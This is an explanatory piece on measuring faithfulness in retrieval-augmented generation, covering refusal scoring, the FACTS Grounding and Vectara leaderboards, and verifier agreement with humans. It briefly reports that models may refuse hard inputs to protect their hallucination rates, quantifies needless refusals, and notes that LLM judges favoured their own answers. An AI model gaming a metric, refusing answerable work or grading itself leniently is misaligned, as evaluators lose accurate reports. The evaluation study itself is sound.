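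Suppose the airline asks 100 questions, of which the corpus can answer 80. The system declines all 20 unanswerable questions and 20 of the answerable ones. Of the 60 answers it gives, 54 are fully supported.

| Treatment of refusals | Strict answer score |
|---|---|
| Every refusal passes | 94 of 100 (94%) |
| Leave refusals out | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| A refusal passes only if the corpus has no answer | 74 of 100 (74%) |
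| Every refusal fails | 54 of 100 (54%) |

For a system that should answer only from its documents, the 74% is the fairest single figure, because the airline wants the system to decline questions the documents can't answer. Calculating it requires someone to mark in advance which questions the documents can answer. The counts behind it are also worth reporting, because they would show the airline that the 20 needless refusals lowered the score more than the 6 answers with unsupported claims. The airline would then probably work on the search step first.

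The treatment of refusals can change how real models rank, because models differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Cheng and colleagues also gave models factual questions to answer from memory. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each got about 16% of all the questions right. But GPT-5 mini declined 68% of them and got half of the rest right, while Grok 4 Fast declined 14% and got 18% of the rest right. GPT-5 mini therefore scores far higher if refusals are left out, but about the same as Grok 4 Fast if they count as failures.

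Some replies only resemble refusals. "Our rules don't give a payment time" is a claim about the corpus. A reply that gives the 60-day deadline and then declines to estimate the payment time is a normal answer with one gap, which coverage will measure. A greeting or a question to the passenger has no claims but isn't a refusal, so it needs to be counted separately.

### Supported or merely not contradicted

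Some tools use a much weaker formula under the same name:

not-contradicted rate = 1 − (contradicted claims / all claims)

The not-contradicted rate counts unsettled claims in the system's favour. The airline's answer has two supported claims and two unsettled ones, so it scores 100%, compared with a support rate of 50%. It would still score 100% if the model had invented a ten-day limit, because the documents don't cover payment times. With no documents at all, every claim is unsettled, so the support rate is 0% and the not-contradicted rate is 100%.

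Bal and Puhan tested almost exactly this case in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (May 2026). They compared five search methods on 250 biomedical questions, with GPT-4o mini writing the answers from the passages found. They scored the answers with DeepEval, an open-source evaluation toolkit, with GPT-4o mini also serving as the judge. For comparison, they ran the system once without any documents.

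| Condition | DeepEval faithfulness | DeepEval answer relevancy |
|---|---|---|
| Five search methods | 0.893 to 0.902 | 0.658 to 0.701 |
| No documents | 0.978 | 0.287 |

In Bal and Puhan's test, the system given no context got the best faithfulness score. They call this an artefact, because the metric looks for claims that contradict the context and an empty context can't be contradicted. But their description of the method defines the same metric as whether the context supports every claim. Since even people who have just run the tool describe it in both ways, someone who reads a faithfulness score in a product brochure is unlikely to know which definition it uses.

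Refusals may also explain part of the 0.978. The prompt told the model to reply "Insufficient evidence in provided sources" when the documents didn't have enough information, and that reply contains nothing for the documents to contradict. It would also score badly on relevancy, which rates how directly an answer addresses the question.

The weaker formula passes claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. In tests by Jafari and colleagues, these claims were the largest group for every model on every set of questions. In a document-bound system, they are also the claims most likely to have come from the model's memory, so the weaker formula misses much of what the airline wants to measure. The airline can check which formula a tool uses by giving it an ordinary answer and an empty document.

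### FACTS Grounding

Two public leaderboards illustrate these choices. Google's FACTS Grounding gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request, and an instruction to use only the document. People wrote the 1,719 prompts, which cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. About half are public. According to Google DeepMind (2025), the machine-learning competition site Kaggle keeps the private ones and runs the tests.

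To pass, an answer must meet the request, which rules out empty replies like the one about third-quarter revenue, and the document must support every claim in it that needs support. Each judge's score is the share of answers that pass both checks, and the final score is the mean over the judges. This is a strict answer score with a filter for evasive answers, except that an answer counts as half a pass when two judges disagree on it.

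Jacovi and colleagues used three judges in version 1, which Google launched in December 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They found that models rated their own answers about 3% higher on average than those of other models. The judges also differed in strictness. Before the filter, Gemini 1.5 Pro passed 91.4% of Gemini 1.5 Flash's answers to the public prompts, while GPT-4o passed 82.0%.

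The filter lowered scores by 1 to 5% and swapped the order of the top two models. Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 85.8% to 82.9%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. The filter was deliberately mild, rejecting an answer only if all three judges agreed to reject it. It was also not very accurate, since the judges were right on 67% to 70% of 450 answers with human labels, and giving every answer the same label would have been right on 67%.

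The filter also doesn't measure coverage. Jacovi and colleagues left the document out of the filter's prompt because the judges performed best when they saw only the request and the answer. A judge that hasn't seen the document can reject a vague answer but can't detect that a specific one omitted half of the document's relevant content.

Version 2, which Google DeepMind announced on 9 December 2025, has the same prompts and the same two checks. What changed is the judging. Cheng and colleagues replaced the three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the instructions for the grounding check. They compared old and new judges on 320 answers that people had labelled. Their published rates imply that 252 of these were grounded and 68 were not, with the following verdicts:

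| Judge | Ungrounded answers caught (of 68) | Grounded answers rejected (of 252) | All answers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old instructions | 10 | 3 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, old instructions | 20 | 29 | 85% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old instructions | 19 | 54 | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new instructions | 33 | 42 | 77% |
| GPT-5, new instructions | 46 | 69 | 64% |

The new judges catch many more bad answers, but they also reject more good ones. People passed 79% of the 320 answers. The old judges would have given the set an average of 86%, and the new ones give it 70%, so changing the judges alone lowers the score by about 16 points.

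Published scores dropped by a similar amount. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* page lists 85.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 87.8% for a June preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which seem to be version 1 results. Under version 2, Cheng and colleagues report 69.9% and 74.2%. The exact model versions may differ, but there is no reason to think the models became less faithful. A plot of progress over time therefore needs a new line starting in December 2025.

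### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, which sells document-search and error-detection software, has ranked models on summarising since 2023. According to Vectara, each model currently receives an article and must summarise it in no more than 20% of its length, using only what the article contains. The company's detector, HHEM, then scores the whole summary between 0 and 1. Summaries that score below 0.5 count as hallucinations, and the headline figure is their share of all summaries.

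The answer is not divided into claims. One bad detail may or may not pull a long summary's score below 0.5, whereas FACTS Grounding instructs its judge to fail an answer that contains one.

A model that can't summarise an article may reply with a fixed sentence, and Vectara leaves these refusals out of the hallucination rate. Alongside that rate, it publishes the average summary length and the answer rate, which is the share of articles that the model did summarise. Vectara explains that a model could refuse difficult articles to protect its hallucination rate. Its chart of the 25 best models includes only those that answered at least 95% of the time. The hallucination rate doesn't penalise a summary for leaving out the main point, so the average length is the only hint that a model achieved a low rate by writing very little.

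By 2025 the original set of about 1,000 articles had become too easy. In Vectara's table of 29 April 2025, the best model had a hallucination rate of 0.7%, and many others were so close behind that the ranking meant little. In November the company moved to a new set of more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens and about half of them technically dense. One example is a passage from a chip manual about which pins set the boot mode.

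The rates rose sharply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate on the new set, 3.3%, which was more than four times the lowest rate in April. Gemini 3 Pro, then newly released, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were higher on the dense articles than on the simple ones, and generally rose with article length. Vectara had also changed the prompt, so the new articles may not account for the entire rise.

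The company's researchers run a second leaderboard, described by Tamber and colleagues. Its scores come from FaithJudge, the judge that is given other labelled answers about the same source.

### Why the two leaderboards don't compare

The latest scores that cover many models at once are those from the two relaunches in late 2025:

| Model | FACTS Grounding v2, December 2025: answers passed | Vectara, November 2025: summaries flagged |
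|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | – |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | Over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 13.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61.8% | Over 10% |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | Over 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | – | 3.3% |

By 25 March 2026, GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding with 76.17%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Newer models have since replaced nearly all the models in the table, so it is more useful for understanding the leaderboards than for choosing a model.

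Most FACTS scores have a margin of error of about two points either way, so the order of Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 are also the judges, and if they score their own answers higher, as the earlier judges did, that alone could decide the order.

Gemini 3 Pro failed 31% of the time on FACTS Grounding and 13.6% of the time on Vectara's leaderboard, but this difference doesn't show that summarising is the safer use. The two benchmarks use different tasks and documents. FACTS Grounding also asks for long answers, which have more chances to fail, while Vectara caps the length. An evasive answer counts as a failure on FACTS Grounding but can pass on Vectara's leaderboard. A refusal lowers the score on FACTS Grounding if the judges agree that it doesn't meet the request, but Vectara excludes refusals from its rate. The verifiers are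 also different, and the change of judges on FACTS Grounding made a difference of about 16 points by itself, which is nearly the entire gap between the two failure rates.

Both leaderboards also give the model the text it needs, so neither tests choosing the right text, a step that often goes wrong in a company's document system. A model can rank first on either without having to detect that D2 replaced D1.

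## Comparing the score with human judgement

The old and new judges for FACTS Grounding differed by about 16 points on the same 320 answers, and nobody could tell from the scores alone which were more accurate. To find out, an evaluator needs labels from people who have read the documents. Comparing those labels with the verifier's verdicts is the main test of criterion validity.

### Labelling a sample of claims

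The airline could run the comparison as follows:

1. Put the same questions to at least two versions of the system and split the answers into claims.
2. Draw a few hundred claims, including plenty that the verifier rejected.
3. Have two people label each claim alone, under the written rule.
4. Measure how often they agree, then have someone who knows the documents settle the rest.
5. Compare the verifier's verdicts with the settled labels, separately for each version of the system.

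The labellers should work from the same text as the verifier and shouldn't see its verdicts. In *ragR*, a software package for building and scoring RAG systems, Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave two annotators a written protocol and the exact statements and passages that their LLM judge had received. The annotators could not search the web, use AI tools or rely on their own knowledge of the subject, and they could not discuss labels until both had finished.

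Unsupported claims are often rare, so a random sample may contain too few to show whether the verifier catches them. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by taking 50 claims from each of six models, balanced between those VeriScore had accepted and those it had rejected.

When a sample contains equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, the results need to be weighted to reflect the full set. Suppose the airline's verifier accepted 900 of 1,000 claims and rejected 100, and people label 100 from each group. They find that 5 of the accepted claims and 70 of the rejected ones are unsupported. Each accepted claim in the sample represents nine in the full set, so the full set contains about 45 + 70 = 115 unsupported claims. The verifier rejected 70 of them, or about 61%. Without weighting, the estimate would be 70 of 75, or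 93%.

### Raw agreement, kappa and balanced accuracy

Raw agreement is the share of claims to which two labellers give the same label. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the raw agreement, and *pₑ* is the agreement expected if both labellers assigned labels at random but kept their own proportions of each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

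Both measures treat the two labellers alike, so they suit a comparison between two people. Balanced accuracy instead assumes the human labels are correct. It averages the verifier's sensitivity (the share of supported claims it approves) and its specificity (the share of unsupported claims it rejects).

The 100 claims used earlier to explain discriminant validity show how far the measures can diverge. The documents support 91 of them, and three of the nine unsupported claims are true.

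| Verifier | Supported claims approved (of 91) | Unsupported claims rejected (of 9) | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 91 | 0 | 91% | 0 | 50% |
| Ignores the documents and approves what is true | 90 | 6 | 96% | 0.73 | 83% |
| Reads the documents and makes some mistakes | 82 | 8 | 90% | 0.56 | 89% |

The verifier that reads the documents has the lowest raw agreement of the three, below even the one that approves everything. Kappa is zero for the verifier that approves everything, because its 91% agreement is what chance alone would give. But kappa is still higher for the verifier that never opens the documents than for the one that reads them. Balanced accuracy is highest for the document reader, although with only nine unsupported claims, a single verdict changes specificity by 11 percentage points.

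None of these figures would reveal that a verifier is judging truth instead of support if the two nearly always coincide in the sample.

A one-sided sample also makes it hard to tell whether people agree with each other. In *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), human annotators rated the faithfulness of 100 answers from 1 to 5, with an average of 4.78. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement related to kappa that also works for ordered scales, was 0.01. The paper attributes this to the lack of variation in the ratings, not to real disagreement. That is plausible, since the averaged ratings still correlated at 0.59 with those of an automatic judge. But with so few bad answers in the sample, we can't tell whether people would recognise one.

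### Five verifiers on LLM-AggreFact

Godbole and Jia found that balanced accuracy can also hide a lot. They tested five verifiers (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three MiniCheck models) on LLM-AggreFact. This benchmark, published with MiniCheck, combines 11 datasets of claims, documents and human labels. One dataset has four distinct parts, so they reported results for 14 sets. The verifiers are old by now, but the best of them scored about 77%, not far behind the benchmark's November 2026 leaders at 79.5%.

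The two best verifiers, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had almost the same average balanced accuracy but often rejected different claims. Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both rejected by the number that at least one rejected. If each verifier rejects 100 claims and 60 are the same, the result is 60/140, or 43%. This overlap was below 50% on five of the 14 sets and below 65% on nine. A developer who reads the rejected claims to find out what a system does wrong could therefore reach different conclusions with each verifier.

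On ExpertQA, a set of long answers to questions, the two verifiers made nearly opposite errors:

| Verifier | Supported claims approved | Unsupported claims rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 53.1% | 60.8% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 53.2% | 66.8% | 60.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B differ by less than one point in balanced accuracy. But at these error rates, if the documents supported 80% of a system's claims, GPT-4 Turbo would mark about 64% of the claims as supported and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B about 49%.

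Godbole and Jia found such gaps when they calculated error rates for individual systems. The figures below are for one system in TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries, except for the balanced accuracies, which are for the whole set.

| Labeller | Balanced accuracy | Claims rejected | Summaries with a rejected claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 19% | 49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 6% | 19% |
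| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8% | 31% | 79% |

The errors are larger for whole summaries. Under a strict answer score, this system would get 81% from GPT-4 Turbo and 21% from MiniCheck-RoBERTa, compared with 51% from the human labels.

The direction of the error also varied between datasets. GPT-4 Turbo was too lenient on these dialogues, but all five verifiers tended to overstate error rates on RAGTruth, a collection that includes summaries and answers to questions. On one set of news summaries in RAGTruth, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the lowest error rate among small models by 7.3 points and the lowest among large models by 0.8. If a verifier's error differs between systems, it can distort a comparison of them even when its average error is small.

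To test rankings, Godbole and Jia compared pairs of systems, checking whether the difference in their error rates was statistically significant under the human labels and under the verifier's. Across the eight sets with at least six systems, GPT-4 Turbo was wrong on 26% of the pairs on average and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on 20%. The verifiers either showed significant differences that were absent from the human labels or missed ones that were present, but none reversed a significant difference. On TofuEval-MediaSum, for example, the human labels showed no significant difference in any of the 15 pairs, whereas GPT-4 Turbo's labels showed five.

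Verifiers were also influenced by shared wording. Godbole and Jia measured the share of adjacent word pairs in a claim that also occur in the document. Among summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most heavily from the source. They were also more likely to reject supported claims that used different words. In the airline example, a verifier might miss the error in a claim that copies nearly all of D3 but replaces "original card" with "original account". It might also reject "You'll get the money back the way you paid", a fair paraphrase that shares hardly any words with D3.

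Claims that draw on distant parts of a document caused further errors. Godbole and Jia ran Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B on whole documents and then on chunks of about 500 words, taking the highest chunk score for each claim. On a set of claims from Wikipedia, the model wrongly rejected 16% of supported claims when given whole documents and 36% when given chunks. Across the datasets, verdicts changed from "supported" to "unsupported" most often when no single chunk contained all the wording that the claim shared with the document.

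All these results depend on the human labels being correct, and Godbole and Jia acknowledge that they may not be. Seo and colleagues found many wrong or ambiguous labels in similar datasets, so some of the verifiers' apparent errors are probably labelling errors. But bad labels can't explain why two verifiers reject different claims, or why one reports four times as many failed summaries as another.

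### People and GPT-4o at TREC

*Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o and also examined human errors. It covered 45 submissions to the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly series of shared tests for search systems. The submissions answered questions on 36 topics, with citations for the sentences in each answer. Reading every cited passage would have cost too much, so the human judges and GPT-4o checked each sentence only against the first passage it cited. They labelled each sentence as having full support, partial support or no support.

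For 22 topics, people labelled 6,742 sentences from scratch. For the other 14, they labelled 4,165 sentences after seeing GPT-4o's label.

| Condition | Same label | People: no support | GPT-4o: no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 56% | 35% | 18% |
| After seeing GPT-4o's label | 72% | 31% | 19% |

The label counts imply a kappa of about 0.33 when people labelled from scratch and 0.57 when they saw GPT-4o's label. Seeing the label may not explain the whole rise, because the topics also differed, but it probably swayed people on borderline cases. The starkest disagreements, where GPT-4o chose "full support" and people chose "no support", were no rarer, at 5.9% of sentences from scratch and 6.3% with the labels visible. An evaluator testing a verifier should therefore hide its verdicts from the labellers.

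GPT-4o was more lenient than the human judges. For 15.1% of all sentences labelled from scratch, the person chose "no support" and GPT-4o chose "partial support", the most common disagreement that Thakur and colleagues single out. This disagreement would not matter under the airline's rule, which counts partial support as unsupported. Merging the two lower labels would raise agreement from 56% to about 74%, and kappa from 0.33 to about 0.47, based on the published figures.

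Despite these disagreements, people and GPT-4o ranked the submissions similarly. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was above 0.79, so about nine in ten pairs of submissions were in the same order in both rankings. Differences in individual verdicts tend to average out over many sentences if they affect all systems alike. The 45 submissions probably also differed more in quality than the six or so systems in each of Godbole and Jia's datasets, where people could not tell many of the systems apart either.

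Thakur and colleagues then sampled 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the original human judge disagreed, and had an independent person label them from scratch. In the first condition, that person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the sentences, with the original judge on 31%, and with neither on the rest. In the second condition, the independent person agreed with GPT-4o on 52% and with the original judge on 37%.

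The original judges sometimes missed a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also occasionally rated sentences as fully supported when the passage didn't back them up, and Thakur and colleagues suspect the judges were drawing on their own knowledge of the topic. GPT-4o sometimes overlooked the end of a sentence, confused similar terms such as "police" and "security specialists", or rated a sentence as partially supported only because the passage was about the same subject.

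Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to people. The second look gives only limited support for this, because it relied on one person and covered only sentences on which people and GPT-4o had disagreed. The judges also seem to have used the scale differently. The independent person chose "full support" half of the time, GPT-4o chose "partial support" about half of the time, and the original judges chose "no support" 47% of the time. Llama 3.1 405B, which labelled the same sentences, also agreed more with GPT-4o than with the original judges, but two language models can give the same wrong label.

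### What a disagreement proves

Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, argue that a disagreement between people and an LLM judge doesn't show which side is wrong. In their view, the best labels for a search system, which they call gold labels, come from someone who knows the subject and really needed the information. Labels from hired annotators and from LLMs are both third-party guesses at what that person would have thought. To reject LLM judges, a critic would have to show that LLM labels differ from gold labels more often than annotators' labels do. Thomas and colleagues also cite evidence that people aren't fully consistent. In one study, human judges who saw two nearly identical documents for the same search gave them the same label only 76% to 85% of the time.

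The argument is sound, and the TREC study illustrates it well, but it matters less for support than for most things a search engine tries to deliver. Anyone with the documents can check support, while only the searcher knows whether a result was satisfying. For the airline, the gold labeller is a member of staff who knows the documents and the written rule, rather than the passenger. When there is a disagreement, that person can ask which words each side relied on. If the verifier rejected "The money goes to your original card" and a labeller points to the line in D3, the verifier was wrong. Some disagreements can't be settled this way, such as the one over "two months" before the airline required exact deadlines, and these reveal a gap in the rule.

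The same person should also review some claims on which everyone agreed. Two labellers and an LLM judge could all approve the seven-day refund because they know EU law, and checking only the disagreements would miss that error.

Thomas and colleagues add that agreement doesn't prove validity either, because two measures can rise and fall together when both depend on some other property. Their example is a relevance score that agrees with users' clicks only because both are affected by key terms in a page's title.

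### Faithfulness scores and answer quality

Brabant (2026) encountered this problem in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* while testing tools that many companies use. Employees of a telecommunications company wrote 96 questions in French about 479 business documents. A RAG system answered them using GPT-3.5 and five retrieved passages per question. Brabant scored the answers with metrics from the software libraries Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik.

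Two colleagues rated each answer from 1 to 5, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.85. An answer got a 5 if it was factual and relevant with the right amount of detail, a 4 if it was factual but had too little useful information or too much clutter, a 3 if it was partly correct, a 2 if it was factually wrong, and a 1 if it was off-topic. "I don't know" got a 3 if the reference answer contained the information.

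The four metrics called "faithfulness" or "hallucination" correlated only weakly with these ratings. METEOR, an older formula based on word overlap with a reference answer, did surprisingly well, and RAGChecker's metrics for overall answer quality did best. Brabant expected the weak correlation for the faithfulness metrics because they compare the answer with the retrieved passages and do not use the reference answer.

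The ratings measured overall quality, not only faithfulness. If the airline's search returns only D1, "You have 90 days" is faithful to the retrieved passages, but a person using Brabant's scale gives it a 2. "You have 60 days" is faithful to D2 but leaves out the original card, so it might get a 4. Even a perfect faithfulness metric could therefore correlate weakly with these ratings. Brabant reasonably concludes that a metric with a poor correlation doesn't measure overall quality, but such a metric could still measure support. Testing this would require people to label whether the documents support each answer.

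High correlations can be just as misleading if they come from a single system. Brabant imagines a metric that estimates how difficult a question is and never looks at the answer. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so the metric would correlate with people's ratings. In this invented example, two systems answer the same two questions:

| | Easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
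| Metric, same for both systems | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| People's rating of system A | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| People's rating of system B | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

Among each system's answers, the metric is higher where people's ratings are higher. But it averages 0.6 for both systems, although people clearly prefer A, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

Something like this may have happened in the study. One RAGChecker metric that should measure only search quality correlated at nearly 0.7 with people's ratings of the answers. Brabant finds it implausible that search quality alone explains so strong a correlation, and suspects that the metric partly reflects how hard the question is or how easy the answer is to extract from the passages.

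Comparing answers from at least two systems to the same question prevents differences in question difficulty from affecting the result. An evaluator can check whether the metric gives a higher score to the answer that people prefer, or calculate the correlation between metric scores and human ratings across systems for each question and average the correlations.

### Why some studies find high agreement

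Several studies from 2026 report much closer agreement between verifiers and people. Rehman and colleagues had GPT-4o mini and two annotators check 383 statements from answers about an anatomy textbook, a policy brief and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. They describe the agreement on faithfulness as very strong.

| Source | People with each other | Judge with people | Kappa, judge with people |
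|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy textbook | 95% | 90% | 0.26 |
| Policy brief | 95% | 93% | −0.01 |
| *Alice* | 96% | 90% | 0.30 |

Every question had an answer in the source, so nearly all the statements were supported. The two annotators' agreement figures imply that they rejected about 6% to 8% of the statements on average. A judge that approved every statement would therefore have matched them on about 94%, 94% and 92% of statements, slightly more often than GPT-4o mini did. Rehman and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o mini and the annotators seldom rejected the same statements.

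They attribute the low kappas to the scarcity of unsupported statements and also report Gwet's AC1, which uses a lower estimate of chance agreement when one label dominates. With two labels, it replaces *pₑ* with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of claims that the two labellers call supported. The judge's AC1 was between 0.89 and 0.93. But the verifier in the earlier example, which approves everything, would also have an AC1 of 0.90, so a high AC1 isn't evidence that a judge detects unsupported claims. The two annotators reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75 on the same statements, which suggests that the scarcity of unsupported statements doesn't fully explain the judge's low kappas.

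In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) had two experts rate 50 answers for faithfulness. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.96 with each other and more than 0.77 with the scores from Ragas, which used GPT-5.1 as its judge. In the study's main tests, the pipelines' average faithfulness scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.94. If the 50 answers varied as widely, high correlations would be easier to reach than in a sample where nearly every answer is good. GPT-5.1's scores agreed less well with those of another strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, with a correlation of only 0.44 on 220 examples. Levy and colleagues advise relying on comparisons between pipelines rather than on exact scores.

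The audit by Amatya and colleagues is stronger evidence because VeriScore had accepted about half of the 300 claims and rejected the rest, so a scorer that accepted every claim would have done badly. Two of the researchers labelled the claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims (kappa 0.50), and VeriScore agreed with their consensus on 84% (kappa 0.65). The evidence used to check the claims came from web searches, so the result may not carry over to a company's documents.

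Differences in method therefore account for much of the apparent conflict. Rehman and colleagues used two labels and short statements, most of them supported. At TREC, people chose among three labels for whole sentences and found full support for only 41% of those they labelled from scratch. FaithBench deliberately used hard cases, and detectors did little better than guessing on them. A stronger judge can't explain why agreement was higher in *ragR* than at TREC, because *ragR* used GPT-4o mini, a smaller and weaker model than the GPT-4o used at TREC.

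Separate accuracy figures for accepted and rejected claims are more useful than any single measure of agreement. Where both human judges agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so its support rates were probably too low. An evaluator can also use human labels that show such errors to correct the score.

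## Testing the score by changing answers and documents on purpose

Human labels are expensive, and a sample in which nearly every true claim is also supported can't show whether a verifier detects truth or support. Evaluators can avoid both problems by changing an answer or a document on purpose, because they know in advance what should happen to the score. The score should fall if the airline's staff change "60 days" to "45 days" in a supported answer, and stay the same if they only reword the sentence.

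Thomas and colleagues trace the idea to Cronbach and Meehl, who proposed checking a measure on two groups that differ in the property. Evaluators can create such a difference by making a search system or language model worse by a known amount, though they can't make one better at will. Thomas and colleagues call this a controlled degradation, and they have removed sources from their own systems to test measures of grounding. Because evaluators choose how much worse to make the system, they can also see how sensitive the score is, and whether it falls steadily or only beyond some threshold.

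### A minimal test for the airline

The airline's original answer already contains unsupported claims, so it fails the strict test before anyone damages it. A better starting point is a version that the documents fully support: "You have 60 days to file. The money goes back to your original card. You get a voucher if you ask for one." For a flight cancelled in June 2025, four edits make a minimal test:

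| Version | Edit | Expected support rate | Every claim supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Changed number | "You have 45 days to file." | 2 of 3 | No |
| Dropped condition | "You get a voucher." | 2 of 3 | No |
| Paraphrase | "The deadline for filing is 60 days." | 3 of 3 | Yes |
| Empty sentence | Adds "I hope this makes things clearer." | 3 of 3 | Yes |

When a row gives an unexpected score, the cause can usually be found by reading the claims behind it. If dropping the condition doesn't change the score, the splitter may have put the condition back, or the verifier may have ignored that it was missing. If adding the empty sentence changes the score from 3 of 3 to 3 of 4, the splitter has treated a pleasantry as a claim.

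Staff need to check each edit against the written rule, under which "two months" doesn't count as a paraphrase of "60 days". A false "90 days" is a harder test than a false "45 days" because "90 days" appears in D1, so a verifier that keeps the highest chunk score would approve it.

The staff can also leave the answers unchanged and edit D2 to give 45 days. The verdicts on "60 days" and "45 days" should then swap. Since the answers are the same, their length and fluency can't explain any change in the score.

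An LLM judge may give different verdicts on the same input, so the airline should score the unchanged answers twice and treat any difference as noise. With a few dozen answers, the airline can then report how often the damaged version scored lower, the average drop after damage, and the average change in score after harmless edits.

### Planting errors in the passages

Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, planted errors in the passages so that language models answering from them would repeat the errors. This produces more natural mistakes than editing an answer by hand. One question asked how Caitlin Clark's debut had affected attendance at women's basketball games. The passages reported a 48% rise, and a language model rewrote them to report 35%. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the altered passages. The same three models then judged every answer against the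 original passages, without being told what had changed.

A planted error had to pass five checks:

1. The new value is of the same kind as the old one and fits the grammar.
2. The change alters the answer to the question.
3. Every rewritten passage supports the new value, and none still supports the old one.
4. The old value and any details that would give it away are gone.
5. The original passages contradict the new claim.

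Of 300 planted errors, 275 passed. One of the 25 failures changed the number of Ethereum upgrades that had moved the price, although the question was about Ethereum's benefits and risks for investors.

When an answer adopted the false value, the judges flagged it 84.6% of the time. When it gave both the true and the false value, they flagged it 66.7% of the time. A person checked nine of the misses and found six to be real misses, so the true detection rate may be somewhat higher. Recent judges still seem to miss roughly one planted contradiction in seven, even when told to check the answers for errors.

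The judges also flagged some answers that had avoided the planted error. A person reviewed 25 of these flags and found that 22 identified a different, real error and none was clearly a false alarm. For example, one answer credited a change in lease accounting to the US markets regulator, when the passages attributed it to the accounting standards board. Anyone who runs such a test should therefore check the starting answer for errors first. Otherwise, the test will penalize the verifier for correctly flagging errors that were already there.

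Selvam and Ghosh also tested whether a model is lenient towards its own answers, by comparing its verdict on each answer with those of the other two judges. Averaged over the three models, judging its own answers changed a model's detection rate by −0.5 percentage points (95% interval −2.7 to +1.7). This is reassuring because the first FACTS Grounding judges favoured their own answers, but planted contradictions are more clear-cut than most cases a judge has to decide.

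### Five levels of damage

A useful score should also separate a slightly wrong answer from a very wrong one. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, tested this with 100 questions from Google searches and their reference answers. A language model paraphrased each reference answer to make level A0. A program then picked out dates, names, quantities and similar details, left out any that shared words with the question, and divided the more important of the remaining details into four groups. The language model falsified one group at a time, producing levels A1 to A4. In one example, the date of the US Declaration of Independence changes from July 4, 1776 to August 5, 1776 at A1 and to August 5, 1781 at A2. By A4, the answer also describes the colonies as escaping Spanish rule.

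The researchers scored all 500 answers and correlated the scores with the level of damage. A Pearson correlation of −1 would mean that the score falls linearly as the damage increases, and a Kendall correlation of −1 would mean that the score always ranks the five levels correctly.

| Method | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas factual correctness, with GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Language model splits the answer, entailment model checks the claims | −0.82 to −0.83 | −0.94 to −0.96 |
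| Six LLM judges, each giving one grade from 1 to 5 | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |

Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that pipelines that split answers into claims clearly outperform LLM judges. The closest comparison is between two uses of Llama 3.3 70B, which reached −0.74 when it graded whole answers and −0.83 when it only split them into claims for the entailment model.

However, the test's design favours counting claims. Each level falsifies another group of details, so a score equal to the share of correct claims will fall almost in a straight line. A judge with five grades may reasonably give the bottom grade at A3 and then be unable to grade A4 any lower. The judges were also open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, all much weaker than the ones Selvam and Ghosh used. Some of the changes also left the answer to the question correct. For the question of who breaks a tie in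 the US Senate, A1 changes the article of the Constitution and turns "264 times" into "approximately 264 times", but still correctly names the vice president.

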